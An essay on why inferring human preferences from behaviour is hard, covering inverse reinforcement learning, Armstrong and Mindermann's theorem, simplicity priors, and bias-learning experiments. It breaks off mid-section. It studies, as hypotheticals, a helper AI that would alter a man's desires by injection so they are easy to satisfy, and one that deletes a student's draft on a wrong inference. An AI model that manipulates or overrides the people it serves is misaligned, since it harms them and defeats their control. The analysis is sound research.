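# Why inferring human preferences over distant outcomes is hard, even with unlimited computation

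## What is being inferred, and what unlimited computation leaves unsolved

In value learning, an artificial intelligence system infers what a person wants from what that person says and does, then acts on its conclusions. Researchers took up this approach because nobody knows how to write down everything a person cares about, and a capable system that pursues a slightly wrong description can do a lot of damage. People's choices at least provide some evidence of what they want.

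How much a system has to learn depends on what it is for. In 2015 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want), described two ends of a range. In narrow value learning, an assistant learns aims you already have, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday, preferably without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a particular bug without causing new ones. It sticks to those aims, though it may correct mistakes that you would recognise. In ambitious value learning, a system learns your preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing your goals if you died tomorrow, or to rebuild the kind of civilisation you would want if humanity disappeared. It might spend years on subgoals you would never have picked, because it calculates that they serve you better.

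The two kinds differ in whether anyone is around to notice an error. If the assistant books Wednesday, you see the calendar and complain. Nobody is around to complain about the rebuilt civilisation, so the system has to infer your wishes correctly, or nearly so, before it starts. Christiano thought the narrow kind might achieve more than it first appears to, but the difficulty lies with the ambitious kind, even with only one person to please. Combining the preferences of many people is a further question.

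### One driver and four terms

Suppose a woman drives home from work along the river every evening. The river road takes 25 minutes, and the bypass would take 18. A system meant to help her has to work out why she takes the slower road.

Her *policy* is a complete description of what she would do after any sequence of observations. It covers the turns she takes on an ordinary evening, and also what she would do if the radio reported an accident or a colleague praised the bypass over lunch. Most of it concerns evenings that will never happen. Her *reward function* formally represents her preferences by giving each situation or action a number for how much she wants it. It might subtract one point for every minute on the road and add ten for the sight of the water. Her *planner* is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all her habits, false beliefs and lapses of memory.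 *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer the reward function from the behaviour. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán posed an early version of that problem for control systems in 1964.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, relate a person's policy π, reward function R and planner p in one equation, p(R) = π. The planner is a function that takes in a reward function and outputs a policy. A planner and a reward function together account for the person's behaviour when they satisfy this equation, and any such pair is called a *decomposition* of the policy.

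The driver's evening choices can be decomposed in more than one way. In the first, she values the river at ten points and always takes the better route. The river road scores −25 + 10 = −15 and the bypass scores −18, so she takes the river road. In the second, she places no value on the river, but she once tried the bypass during roadworks and still believes that it takes 30 minutes. She compares −25 with −30 and again takes the river road. Her behavior is the same in both cases, but a helpful system should leave her alone in the first and tell her about the bypass in the second.

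More data would help here. Suppose she passes a sign giving the true time for the bypass. If she switches, the roadworks story looks right. If she stays on the river road, it looks wrong, but the first story is no longer the only alternative. A third is that she would love to be home seven minutes sooner and takes the old turning out of habit. If asked, she might say that she likes the river, but people also find reasons for their habits after the fact. Each observation rules out some decompositions and leaves others, and even many observations might not leave only the true one.

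### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano tested that hope by assuming unlimited computation and access to the complete human policy, in the form of a table that lists what the person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The task is then to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He named this the easy goal inference problem. It is easy in that the solver has unlimited computation and complete data, and the answer can take any sensible form and need only be roughly right. He still considered the problem wide open, and thought it would be very hard even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a simple toy universe.

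The essay dates from 2015, about six months before the one on narrow and ambitious value learning. Arbital has an early copy, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, among Christiano's writings on AI control. Most later readers found the essay through Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, who republished it in 2018 in *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts on whether the approach is feasible. Shah placed it after his introduction, *What is ambitious value learning?*. There he defined ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function (here, a reward function) from human behaviour that is good enough that a system maximising it would improve the world more than people could by themselves. In reply to a reader's question, Shah described the easy goal inference problem as ambitious value learning with infinite computing power and infinite data about behaviour.

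Those assumptions remove computing limits, and with them the risk that a learning algorithm will settle on a poor answer because it could not search for a better one. They also remove the problem of missing data. Shah explained that one may place a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulated environment, with fake memories of the life that led there, and watch what happens. So there are no untested situations in which a learned reward function might suddenly fail, and no danger of acting on a half-finished estimate. There are no prediction errors either, because the table already holds every response.

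A commenter objected to the fake memories because someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so these experiments might collect data on someone else. Shah suggested starting from the person as she is today, with her real memories, and varying only what happens next. That seems a sensible fix, and the rest of the argument does not depend on fake memories.

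We would still have to determine which of the driver's actions express what she wants and which are mistakes, as in the river road example. The table lists what she would do in every circumstance, but it doesn't mark which of those actions are mistakes.

The table also includes what she says when somebody asks her what she wants. But these answers are behaviour too, and people misreport their wishes or have never thought about them. In the discussion under his essay, Shah considered a proposal to rely on what people say about how they want their lives to go. He pointed out that this also assumes a theory of error, in which people may be wrong in anything they do except when they describe the lives they want. He thought this theory was better than most and could work. But somebody still has to add the assumption by hand, and the commenter who made the proposal replied that he was almost certainly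 mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

### Why accurate prediction yields only imitation

Most of machine learning is based on the principle that a more accurate model is a better one. This works well when the aim is to match an expert, because a system can predict what the expert would do and then do it. Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to achieve this without special effort. He was interested in what good prediction leaves undone, and wrote that "a perfectly accurate model will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther."

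Strong chess programs play far better than people but predict human moves badly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a version of the self-taught program AlphaZero retrained on human games, which predicts people's moves much more accurately and can be set to predict players of a chosen skill level. Its successor, described in *Maia-2* (2024), predicts better still, with larger gains on errors and blunders than on the best moves. Modelling a player more accurately therefore means predicting her mistakes better, which is of no use to anyone who wants the model to win on her behalf.

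To plan better than the person, a system has to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. This requires an *error model*, an assumption about how her behaviour departs from what would best serve her preferences. Christiano thought that research on inverse reinforcement learning had treated the error model as a detail. He considered it the central problem, because it alone specifies what the system should do differently from the human it learned from.

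Predictive accuracy can't be used to choose the error model either. The driver who loves the river and the driver who takes the old turning out of habit make the same turns, so both accounts predict those turns equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this point. They assume that the observing system has perfect models of the human policy and the environment, so further observation adds nothing because the system can already predict every action. The reward function is still undetermined, and they prove that behaviour alone can never determine it.

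There is what looks like an exception to the claim about mimicry. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes outplay every player in its data. The model assigns a probability to each possible next move, and it outplayed them when sampled at "low temperature", which means nearly always choosing the most likely move. When players make different mistakes on different occasions, the most likely move tends to be better than the one any particular player would have made, just as a vote can be more accurate than the average voter. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill denoising and adds two other ways a model can outperform its sources: skill selection, in which the model relies on whichever source is good at the task, and skill generalization, in which it combines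 knowledge from separate sources.

"No farther" is therefore too strong if it means that a system trained to imitate people can never outperform them. It does hold for a system that reproduces all of their behaviour, including blunders at their usual frequency. Low-temperature sampling instead discards rare choices, which amounts to an error model in which rare choices are mistakes. This assumption works in chess because players' errors are partly scattered, and we can check that it works because the rules define winning. Discarding the driver's rare choices could misrepresent her preferences. Once a month she goes home by the street where she grew up, and that trip would be removed as noise. If she is wrong about the bypass, she is wrong every evening, so the error would remain. The chess result depends on a standard of success independent of the players' behaviour, and nobody has such a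 standard for a person's preferences.

### Driving from A to B and designing a city

Christiano granted that inverse reinforcement learning works in practice in narrow domains, where people behave more or less rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He said it can handle tasks such as driving from A to B, but probably not designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

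*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) tests a reward function for route-finding, learned from 110 million training routes on a road network of some 200 million states. Worldwide, the route suggested by the learned reward function exactly matched the driver's actual route on 49.6 per cent of drives, compared with 42.8 per cent for travel time with hand-tuned penalties and 38.9 per cent for the fastest route alone.

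The choice of planner hardly mattered. In nine test cities, the team tried three models of how drivers weigh the roads ahead. One assumes that a driver considers only the single best route, another that the driver considers all routes, and the third that the driver considers all routes for a limited stretch and the best one after that. With the largest reward model, the three matched 49.9, 50.1 and 50.3 per cent of drives. A somewhat wrong error model makes little difference here, which is a large part of why driving is manageable. The other part is that matching experienced drivers already gives people most of what they want from a map.

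Even so, the learned rewards are not quite preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for driving through it. That reward compensates for the map error, and it gives good directions as long as the error remains. The researchers say that some learned rewards will not reflect users' true preferences. Before training, they also removed trips with loops and unusually long trips, partly to get rid of poor routes, which required a human judgement about which behaviour to count as a mistake. For driving, that judgement is easy, and few people would dispute it.

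Now suppose that one official has sole charge of a city's plan, so there is no question about whose preferences count. She widens the ring road, and ten years later it is as jammed as before. She may have wanted a city of drivers, or she may have wanted short journeys and misjudged how many more people would drive. A system that copies her will widen the next road too. A system designed to do better must decide which explanation is right, and the two lead to different cities. It has few repeated trials to learn from, the consequences spread into housing, trade and the lives of people not yet born, and the plan is hard to reverse by the time anyone could call it a mistake.

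The complete policy includes what the planner would have done after reading an accurate traffic forecast, which is one candidate for her real preference. It also includes what she would have done after reading a report on the shops that the road would close, after living beside the road for a year, and after every other possible briefing, true or misleading, in every order. The driver's case has a nearly obvious test, one road sign with the correct time, but the city's case has many candidate tests that may give different results, and somebody has to decide which of them shows the planner judging well.

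## Why complete knowledge of behaviour does not determine preferences

The city planner's complete policy contains every candidate test of what she wants, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove in a few lines that no analysis of the policy can identify the right test. Most of their paper addresses the obvious reply that we should prefer the simplest explanation.

### Every reward function fits every policy

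In the formal setting, a person moves through a set of states, or situations. A state can include the whole history up to that moment, so the setting can account for memories and earlier remarks. Each pair of state and action gets a reward between −1 and 1. The planner p in p(R) = π may be any function from reward functions to policies, which is the main reason behaviour does not determine preferences.

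Theorem 1 shows that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. It also shows that for any planner p and any policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The first part is true because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives, including R. The second part follows from the definition, because "p can produce π" means that some reward function makes p output π. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say.

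The theorem doesn't depend on a planner that completely ignores what a person wants, which nobody has. A planner that serves every other reward function perfectly and fails only on R would also satisfy the equation. So we can't use behaviour to rule out any reward function until we have ruled out some planners, and behaviour gives no grounds for doing that. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

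Consider a man who eats in the same canteen every day and always takes cake over salad. Here are four accounts of him.

| Account | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How he chooses | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward | Make sure there is cake |
| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward | Give him salad |
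| Reflex | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Leave him alone, since neither dish matters to him |
| Weak-willed | 0 | 1 | Takes anything sweet that he can see | Keep the cake out of sight, or order his salad in advance |

All four accounts predict that he will eat cake every day. Most of us would dismiss the minimiser at once, but some would hesitate between the cake-lover and the weak-willed man, because we have known people of both kinds.

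Observing more of his behaviour doesn't settle which account is right. Suppose the canteen doubles the price of cake and he pays it, and when a friend asks what he wants for lunch, he says cake. The minimiser account still fits if paying and saying "cake" each get a reward of −1 and everything he didn't do gets 0. The reflex account still fits if we add two more reflexes. If he tells his doctor that he wishes he ate more salad, the cake-lover account still fits if he was being polite. These additions look increasingly contrived, but with them all three accounts reproduce what he does.

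Armstrong and Mindermann build on work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who distinguished two milder kinds of ambiguity in 2016. Doubling all of a person's rewards, or adding the same constant to each, changes neither their choices nor the order of their preferences, so this first kind is harmless. The second kind arises when an observer has seen the person in too few environments. Observing more environments can resolve it if the person always chooses optimally, but may not help if the person may be irrational in unknown ways.

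### What a wrong guess can cost

A helper might accept that it doesn't know the reward function and look for a cautious course that does tolerably well under all of them. To see how well this can work, we need the idea of regret. If a helper follows policy π, its regret under reward function R is the best value anyone could have achieved by R minus the value that π achieves:

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

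Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) on agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. For any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

In the canteen, the helper does worst if it serves cake to a man who values cake at −1 and salad at 1, or salad to a man with the opposite tastes. Either man gets −1 when he could have had 1, so the regret is 2. A helper that always serves the same dish risks this. If it tosses a coin instead, either man gets 0 on average, so the expected regret is 1. No other rule has a lower worst-case expected regret, but a regret of 1 is still half the maximum.

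Let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose it occurs under a reward function R′. The reward function −R′ reverses the sign of every reward. Any policy that gains value under R′ loses the same amount under −R′, so its regrets under the two functions add up to at least M, and at least one of them is M/2 or more. Even a cautious helper therefore can't guarantee regret below M/2 while R′ and −R′ are both still possible.

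This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't mean that a real helper would usually do so badly, and some of the reward functions it allows are absurd. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound, and advised the pair to emphasise their result about simplicity instead.

Mistakes can do more harm if the helper can also change the man. A complete policy covers what he would do after manipulation, drugs or surgery. Suppose an injection would make him ask for nothing but tap water. On one account, he is rational throughout and the injection has given him a new desire. On another, he still wants cake, but the injection has cut the connection between what he wants and what he asks for. The policy is consistent with both accounts. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a helper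 may choose the injection even if it gives the "new desire" account only a small probability, because it can pick a new desire that is very easy to satisfy. Whether the helper gains from this depends on how much the man loses by the standard of his old desires. But if he was not fully rational to begin with, the helper always gains from some intervention of this kind, even if only one that makes him pursue his old desires perfectly. Their formalism does not include a right to be left unchanged.

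### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Results like Theorem 1 are common in machine learning, where people call them "no free lunch" theorems. For example, an observer who treats every possible future as equally likely can't learn from the past that the sun will rise tomorrow. The usual remedy, a formal version of Occam's razor, is to give more weight to simple hypotheses. This works in most settings. It also seems to work in the canteen example, since "he likes cake" sounds like a simpler explanation than "he hates cake and always picks what he hates".

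Armstrong and Mindermann measure a decomposition's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and reward function together. They find three useless decompositions that are almost as simple as any decomposition can be.

- The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. This is the reflex account, extended to the man's whole life.
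- The reward function gives 1 to whatever action π prescribes and 0 to every other action, and a "greedy" planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The man wants only to do exactly what he does.
- The reward function gives −1 to whatever action π prescribes and 0 to every other action, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. This is the minimiser account, extended in the same way.

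If we accept the zero reward function, nothing matters to the person. If we accept the greedy planner, he has never made a mistake, and if we accept the minimiser, everything he has done was a mistake. None of these is useful to someone trying to help him. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decompositions degenerate.

The proof that the three degenerate pairs are simple constructs them from the shortest program that outputs any compatible planner and reward function. Applying that planner to the reward function gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner, for instance, is a loop that compares numbers and keeps the action with the largest. If the shortest program is n bits long and the extra lines take c bits, each degenerate pair needs at most n + c bits. For a human being, n would be enormous and c tiny. The true decomposition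 needs at least n bits, so it can be at most c bits shorter than a degenerate pair.

A second result concerns the true decomposition directly. Let (p, R) be the right planner and reward function for the man, and define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is his policy. Since (−p, −R) differs from (p, R) only by two minus signs, a person's preferences and their exact opposite are about equally simple. This seems to me the more damaging of the two results because it holds however simple the true decomposition is.

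Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so even two extra minus signs could make the reversed pair less likely. A difference of 20 bits would make one hypothesis about a million times less likely than another, and the proofs allow for differences of that size. But the reversed pair can be written without the extra minus signs. A planner that minimises discomfort takes no more code than one that maximises comfort, and a program can record a missed meal as a penalty as easily as it can record an eaten one as a reward. Which version is a few bits shorter may depend on the programming language and have nothing to do with the man.

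Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones would count against the greedy planner, which has to run the policy once for every available action, but not against the zero-reward pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. The other two pairs also avoid the penalty if the planner can read the reward function's code, recognise that it only wraps the policy, and run the policy once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone still allows the zero reward function, which is as simple as possible, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But one could then divide the states into two groups and use the zero reward function in one and the greedy planner in the other, splitting the complexity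 between planner and reward function in whatever proportion the rule requires.

### What is proved and what is conjecture

Theorem 1 holds without qualification, but the results about simplicity depend on the programming language, because the same object can have a much longer description in one language than in another. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true decomposition of the man in the canteen and every other decomposition takes millions of characters. Occam's razor would then select the true decomposition, but only because the designer already knew it.

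Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by assuming a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which the constructions above add at most c bits, for some c that we find intuitively small. The assumption is easy to accept because ordinary programming languages have loops, comparisons and minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim to settle the old open question of what makes a language reasonable in general.

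They have proved that the degenerate decompositions are close to the minimum, given a reasonable language, but not that the true decomposition is any further from it. Their Conjecture 9 is that a "reasonable" decomposition, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum. They couldn't easily prove this, because a proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable decomposition, and anyone who had that definition would probably have solved the original problem.

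They give three arguments for the conjecture. One is that a reasonable decomposition has to contain a lot of detail about bias. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The decomposition has to specify how strong anchoring is, for which goods and in which people.

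The next argument is that these details include judgements that the policy doesn't supply. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If the right decomposition depends partly on who makes it, it must contain information that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for several thousand years without finding one. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as an indication, not a proof.

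Some readers have reasonably found these arguments weak. Any program that reproduces a human life will be complex, so the complexity of the true decomposition doesn't show that it is more complex than the alternatives. The true decomposition can also contain more information than the policy without being longer. For example, the rule "multiply each number by itself" contains more information than a printed table of the first million square numbers, because it also gives the next square, but the rule is far shorter. The shortest program for the man's behaviour may first specify what he wants and then how he goes about getting it, and the proofs don't rule this out. The degenerate decompositions would then be slightly longer than the true one, since we would have to build them from it.

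These readers add that the same reasoning would count against Occam's razor in physics. We could reproduce the history of the universe by starting with empty space and adding a "law" that lists everything that happened. If we used the real laws to write the list, it would be only slightly longer than they are. Physicists aren't troubled by this, but they mostly test their laws by prediction, where the split between laws and starting conditions may not matter much. A helper discards the planner and acts on the reward function alone, so it relies entirely on the split between the two being right.

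The conjecture still seems likely to be true, for a reason closer to the second argument than to the other two. A man offers more for one box of chocolates because they taste better, and more for another because his social security number ends in 87. A program can predict both prices without recording that the first difference reflects a preference and the second a mistake. Unless the brain represents preferences and errors separately, and divides them as people would on reflection, the shortest program will leave that information out and somebody will have to add it. The NeurIPS reviewer objected that the submitted version assumed something similar, but found the explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's response convincing. The published version calls it a conjecture.

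Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed decomposition remains. Favouring simplicity might then give us the man's true preferences or their opposite, and we would need at least one further assumption to tell which. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*. They are claims about the planner or the reward function that we can't get from observation, such as "people usually choose what they like". Armstrong and Mindermann don't think we need many, and they hope that a few minimal ones, together with enough data, would settle the rest.

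### Evidence from inside the brain

Theorem 1 covers evidence from behaviour, but not evidence about what goes on in a person's head. Two people could have identical policies and different thoughts. A person may also have desires that he never acts on or mentions, which a brain scan might reveal but a list of his actions could not.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the shared cards. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold, or she can call, in which case they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and calculates from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, infers from his confidence that he holds the tens, and hopes to flatter him by letting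 him win a large pot. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

Suppose we can read the program Alice runs. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Alice calls in both cases, but she wants money in the first and Bob in the second.

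So the program gives us evidence that we can't get from the call. But we understood the program because somebody had labelled one quantity "chance of winning" and another "Bob's behaviour". Neurons have no such labels, so to read a brain in the same way, we would have to work out what its states stand for. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is the old problem of how symbols get their meaning. Then we would have to decide which of the states count as wanting. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that it wouldn't unless we also had a function that takes a snapshot of the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

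Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of intelligent agents, has tried to specify such a function. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. She accepts that any policy is optimal for a utility function (here called a reward function) that rewards following exactly that policy. But she gives each candidate utility function a score that rises with how well the person's behaviour serves it and falls with the length of its description. A utility function that rewards following a particular policy has to describe that policy, so it is about as long as the policy, and the penalty for length cancels what it gains from being served well. "Sweet food is good and queues are bad" is much shorter, so it scores higher if the man's behaviour serves it well.

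This rules out the degenerate decompositions. If nothing matters to the man, he serves his utility function no better than anyone else would, so he earns no credit. If he dislikes cake, he serves his utility function terribly. But the method works because it no longer allows every planner. It infers what the person wants by assuming that he is fairly good at getting it. This assumption doesn't come from observation, so it is normative, though it is mild and most people would grant it. It also makes the weak-willed man look like a cake-lover unless enough of his other behaviour, such as filling his kitchen with vegetables, is evidence that he prefers salad.

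Nobody has shown that the method yields a single answer either. Kosoy first considered the most favourable case, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power whose prior beliefs we know. She conjectured that its behaviour would fix its utility function, apart from differences too small to affect what it does. A later note in the same article says the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true.

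Kosoy identifies a difficulty that seems to me more serious, which arises because people are far from ideal agents. Presumably we can infer someone's utility function exactly only if they pursue it perfectly, in which case they don't need our help. If they pursue it imperfectly, the inference will contain errors, and these may cancel out any benefit a more capable helper could add. She proposes giving the helper some advantage over the person, such as faster hardware, but we don't know how large the errors would be for a human.

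Her broader plan, Physicalist Superimitation, starts from the person as a program, not from a record of his actions. For each of many hypotheses about the universe, the AI would work out which computations the universe is running and which of them behave like agents. It would identify its user by cause and effect, as the agent whose actions it observes and who observes its outputs from the moment it is switched on. It would then infer his utility function from the user as he was before the AI began to influence him, and act on that, so it would have no incentive to alter him. This deals with the case of the man and the injection.

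A program determines what a person would do in every situation, so the AI would get his complete policy from it without experimenting on him. It might also get information about some of his inner mental life, which Kosoy speculates the finished theory would treat as input and output.

The plan is still informal, as she says. The framework it relies on also restricts what an agent can value in what she calls a "bizarre" way. Roughly, it doesn't allow an agent to prefer that the universe run fewer computations, so the destruction of everything has to be the worst possible outcome, whereas people can easily imagine worse. If the framework were repaired, it might settle which physical process is the person, and it would give the AI better evidence than behaviour alone. But the AI would still use the same score to infer what the person wants from that process, and would still assume that he is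 reasonably good at pursuing what he wants.

### How people read one another

In everyday life, inferring what people want from their behaviour seems easy. If a colleague takes the cake, you assume he likes cake. If he first sighs and glances at the salad, you wonder whether he is trying to lose weight. Friends choose presents for one another, and parents can usually tell a hungry child from a tired one. People make these inferences far better than chance and often agree about them, which suggests that it is possible to infer wants from behaviour.

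Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Theorem 1 applies to people too, so people must use more than observation and a preference for simple explanations to infer each other's preferences. They must also share normative assumptions about which desires are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For example, when you see a colleague choose cake, you assume he likes it. You have no evidence against the possibility that he hates cake and always chooses what he hates, but you share with everyone else the assumption that people aren't like that.

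Experience can't justify the assumptions we use to infer preferences from behaviour, because the evidence we get from it is also behaviour. When we guess what someone wants and act on the guess, we judge whether they are pleased by whether they smile or thank us. But a person who always chose the action with the lowest reward would also thank us for a cake, if thanking us were that action. Experience can teach us a great deal about what particular people like, but only once we take smiles as a sign of pleasure.

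This explains why people agree, but it doesn't show that they are right, since two observers who share an assumption will agree even if it is false. Hardly anyone would doubt the assumption in the case of cake. For most purposes, it would be enough for a machine to judge these things as a sensible friend does.

Getting the assumptions into a machine is hard. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it with social skills, which feel easy to us but are very hard to write down as a program. We can't copy out the rules we use because we aren't aware of them. Asking people which of their actions were mistakes doesn't solve this, because people are partly blind to their own biases and their answers can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

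People also sometimes lack shared assumptions about what counts as a mistake, even in simple choices. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's natural answers conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. The gambles involved only a few sums of money with stated probabilities, so these choices were much simpler than anything the city planner has to decide.

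## Separating mistakes from preferences

Behaviour alone can't show which of a person's actions are mistakes, so anyone who builds a system to infer preferences has to supply an error model. In the equation p(R) = π, the error model fixes the planner p, or at least narrows it to a small family. The choice of p then determines which reward function R the system infers.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long their work takes can conclude that she wanted to finish on time. An observer who attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for immediate pleasures might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing. A helper that drew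 this second conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

### The standard error model

The simplest error model says that people always take the best available action, which is false as soon as somebody takes a wrong turning. A common alternative is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which a person may take any action but takes better ones more often:

P(action) = exp(β × value of that action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

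The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the rewards it makes possible later, assuming the person chooses well from then on. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. With β = 2, someone choosing between two dishes takes the better one 88 per cent of the time if their values differ by one point, and 99.75 per cent of the time if they differ by three. Large mistakes are therefore rarer than small ones, which is often true of people.

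Suppose a man gets off a train hungry every Friday. A kiosk at the exit sells sandwiches, which he values at 1, and a restaurant ten minutes away serves a meal that he values at 4. He thinks only five minutes ahead, so he compares a sandwich worth 1 with a walk worth 0. With β = 2, he buys the sandwich with probability e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 88 per cent.

An observer using the Boltzmann model with the same β assumes that he has taken the restaurant into account. To explain the 88 per cent, the observer concludes that the sandwich is worth one point more to him than the restaurant meal, when it is actually worth three points less. If he had thought ten minutes ahead, he would have stopped at the kiosk on about one Friday in 400. Watching him for another year only makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer. The Boltzmann model accounts for random mistakes, but he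 makes this one nearly every week, so the observer takes it for a preference.

### Describing the bias, or learning it

One remedy is to put the bias into the error model. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). The driver who still believes the bypass takes 30 minutes has a false belief. Hyperbolic discounting is a way of valuing the future that makes people change their minds as a reward gets close. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, people typically choose to wait the extra day. After 30 days, some of them would rather have the $100 immediately.

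A common formula for hyperbolic discounting divides a sum of money by 1 + k × the delay in days. With k = 0.2, $100 in 30 days is worth $14.29 now and $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28, so waiting the extra day is better. But $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only $91.67, so taking the $100 is better.

People who discount in this way may or may not foresee that their preference will change. A naive planner sets out for the restaurant, passes the kiosk and gives in. A sophisticated planner knows he would give in, so he takes a longer route that avoids the kiosk. An observer using the Boltzmann model would interpret the detour as an error or a liking for walks. An observer with the right error model can treat it as strong evidence that he wants the restaurant meal.

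This remedy requires someone to know the bias beforehand. Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn the bias from data. They simulated twelve people moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties in seven of the squares. Six of these people made no random slips: an optimal planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one who overestimated the chance that their moves would work, and one who underestimated it. The other six planned in the same ways but made random slips, modeled as Boltzmann noise.

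A neural network had to learn each demonstrator's planner from demonstrations on 8,000 tasks. Without further assumptions, it could have learned a planner that minimises reward, so the team tried two ways of ruling this out. In the first, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the tasks and had it infer the rewards for the other 1,000. In the second, they withheld the true rewards but first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, so that it started out modelling the demonstrator as nearly rational. In both cases, the team also assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in every task.

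They then let a perfect planner act on the inferred rewards. The table shows the percentage of the available reward that the planner collected.

| Method | Average of all twelve | Optimal demonstrator | Optimal demonstrator with random slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes optimal behaviour | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network assumes Boltzmann behaviour | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
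| Network learns the planner, starting from optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Network learns the planner with no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But because the network only approximates planning, it lost about ten points when the demonstrator really was optimal. Shah and colleagues thought that this loss far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their judgement fits the six demonstrators who made no random slips, since the exact calculation did best on all of them, but not most of the noisy ones, on whom it did much worse.

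The network that learned with no assumption of near-rationality predicted behaviour best, but the rewards it inferred were the least useful and almost worthless. When the team moved the walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's moves, against 63.6 per cent for the network that started from optimal planning. This fits Christiano's earlier argument that accurate prediction doesn't reveal what a person wants.

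### When the wrong error model does more harm than the bias

When we try to infer what an irrational person wants from their actions, the irrationality may hide their preferences, or we may be mistaken about the kind of irrationality. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) separated these two problems by simulating people with eight kinds of bias, including Boltzmann noise. Each bias altered one part of the calculation that an ideal planner uses to value its actions. For example, a short-sighted person stopped the calculation after a few steps, and someone with an illusion of control exaggerated the chance of the most likely outcome. In the main tests, an observer saw up to 30 actions and calculated the exact probability of each candidate reward function, so a poor inference algorithm couldn't have distorted the results.

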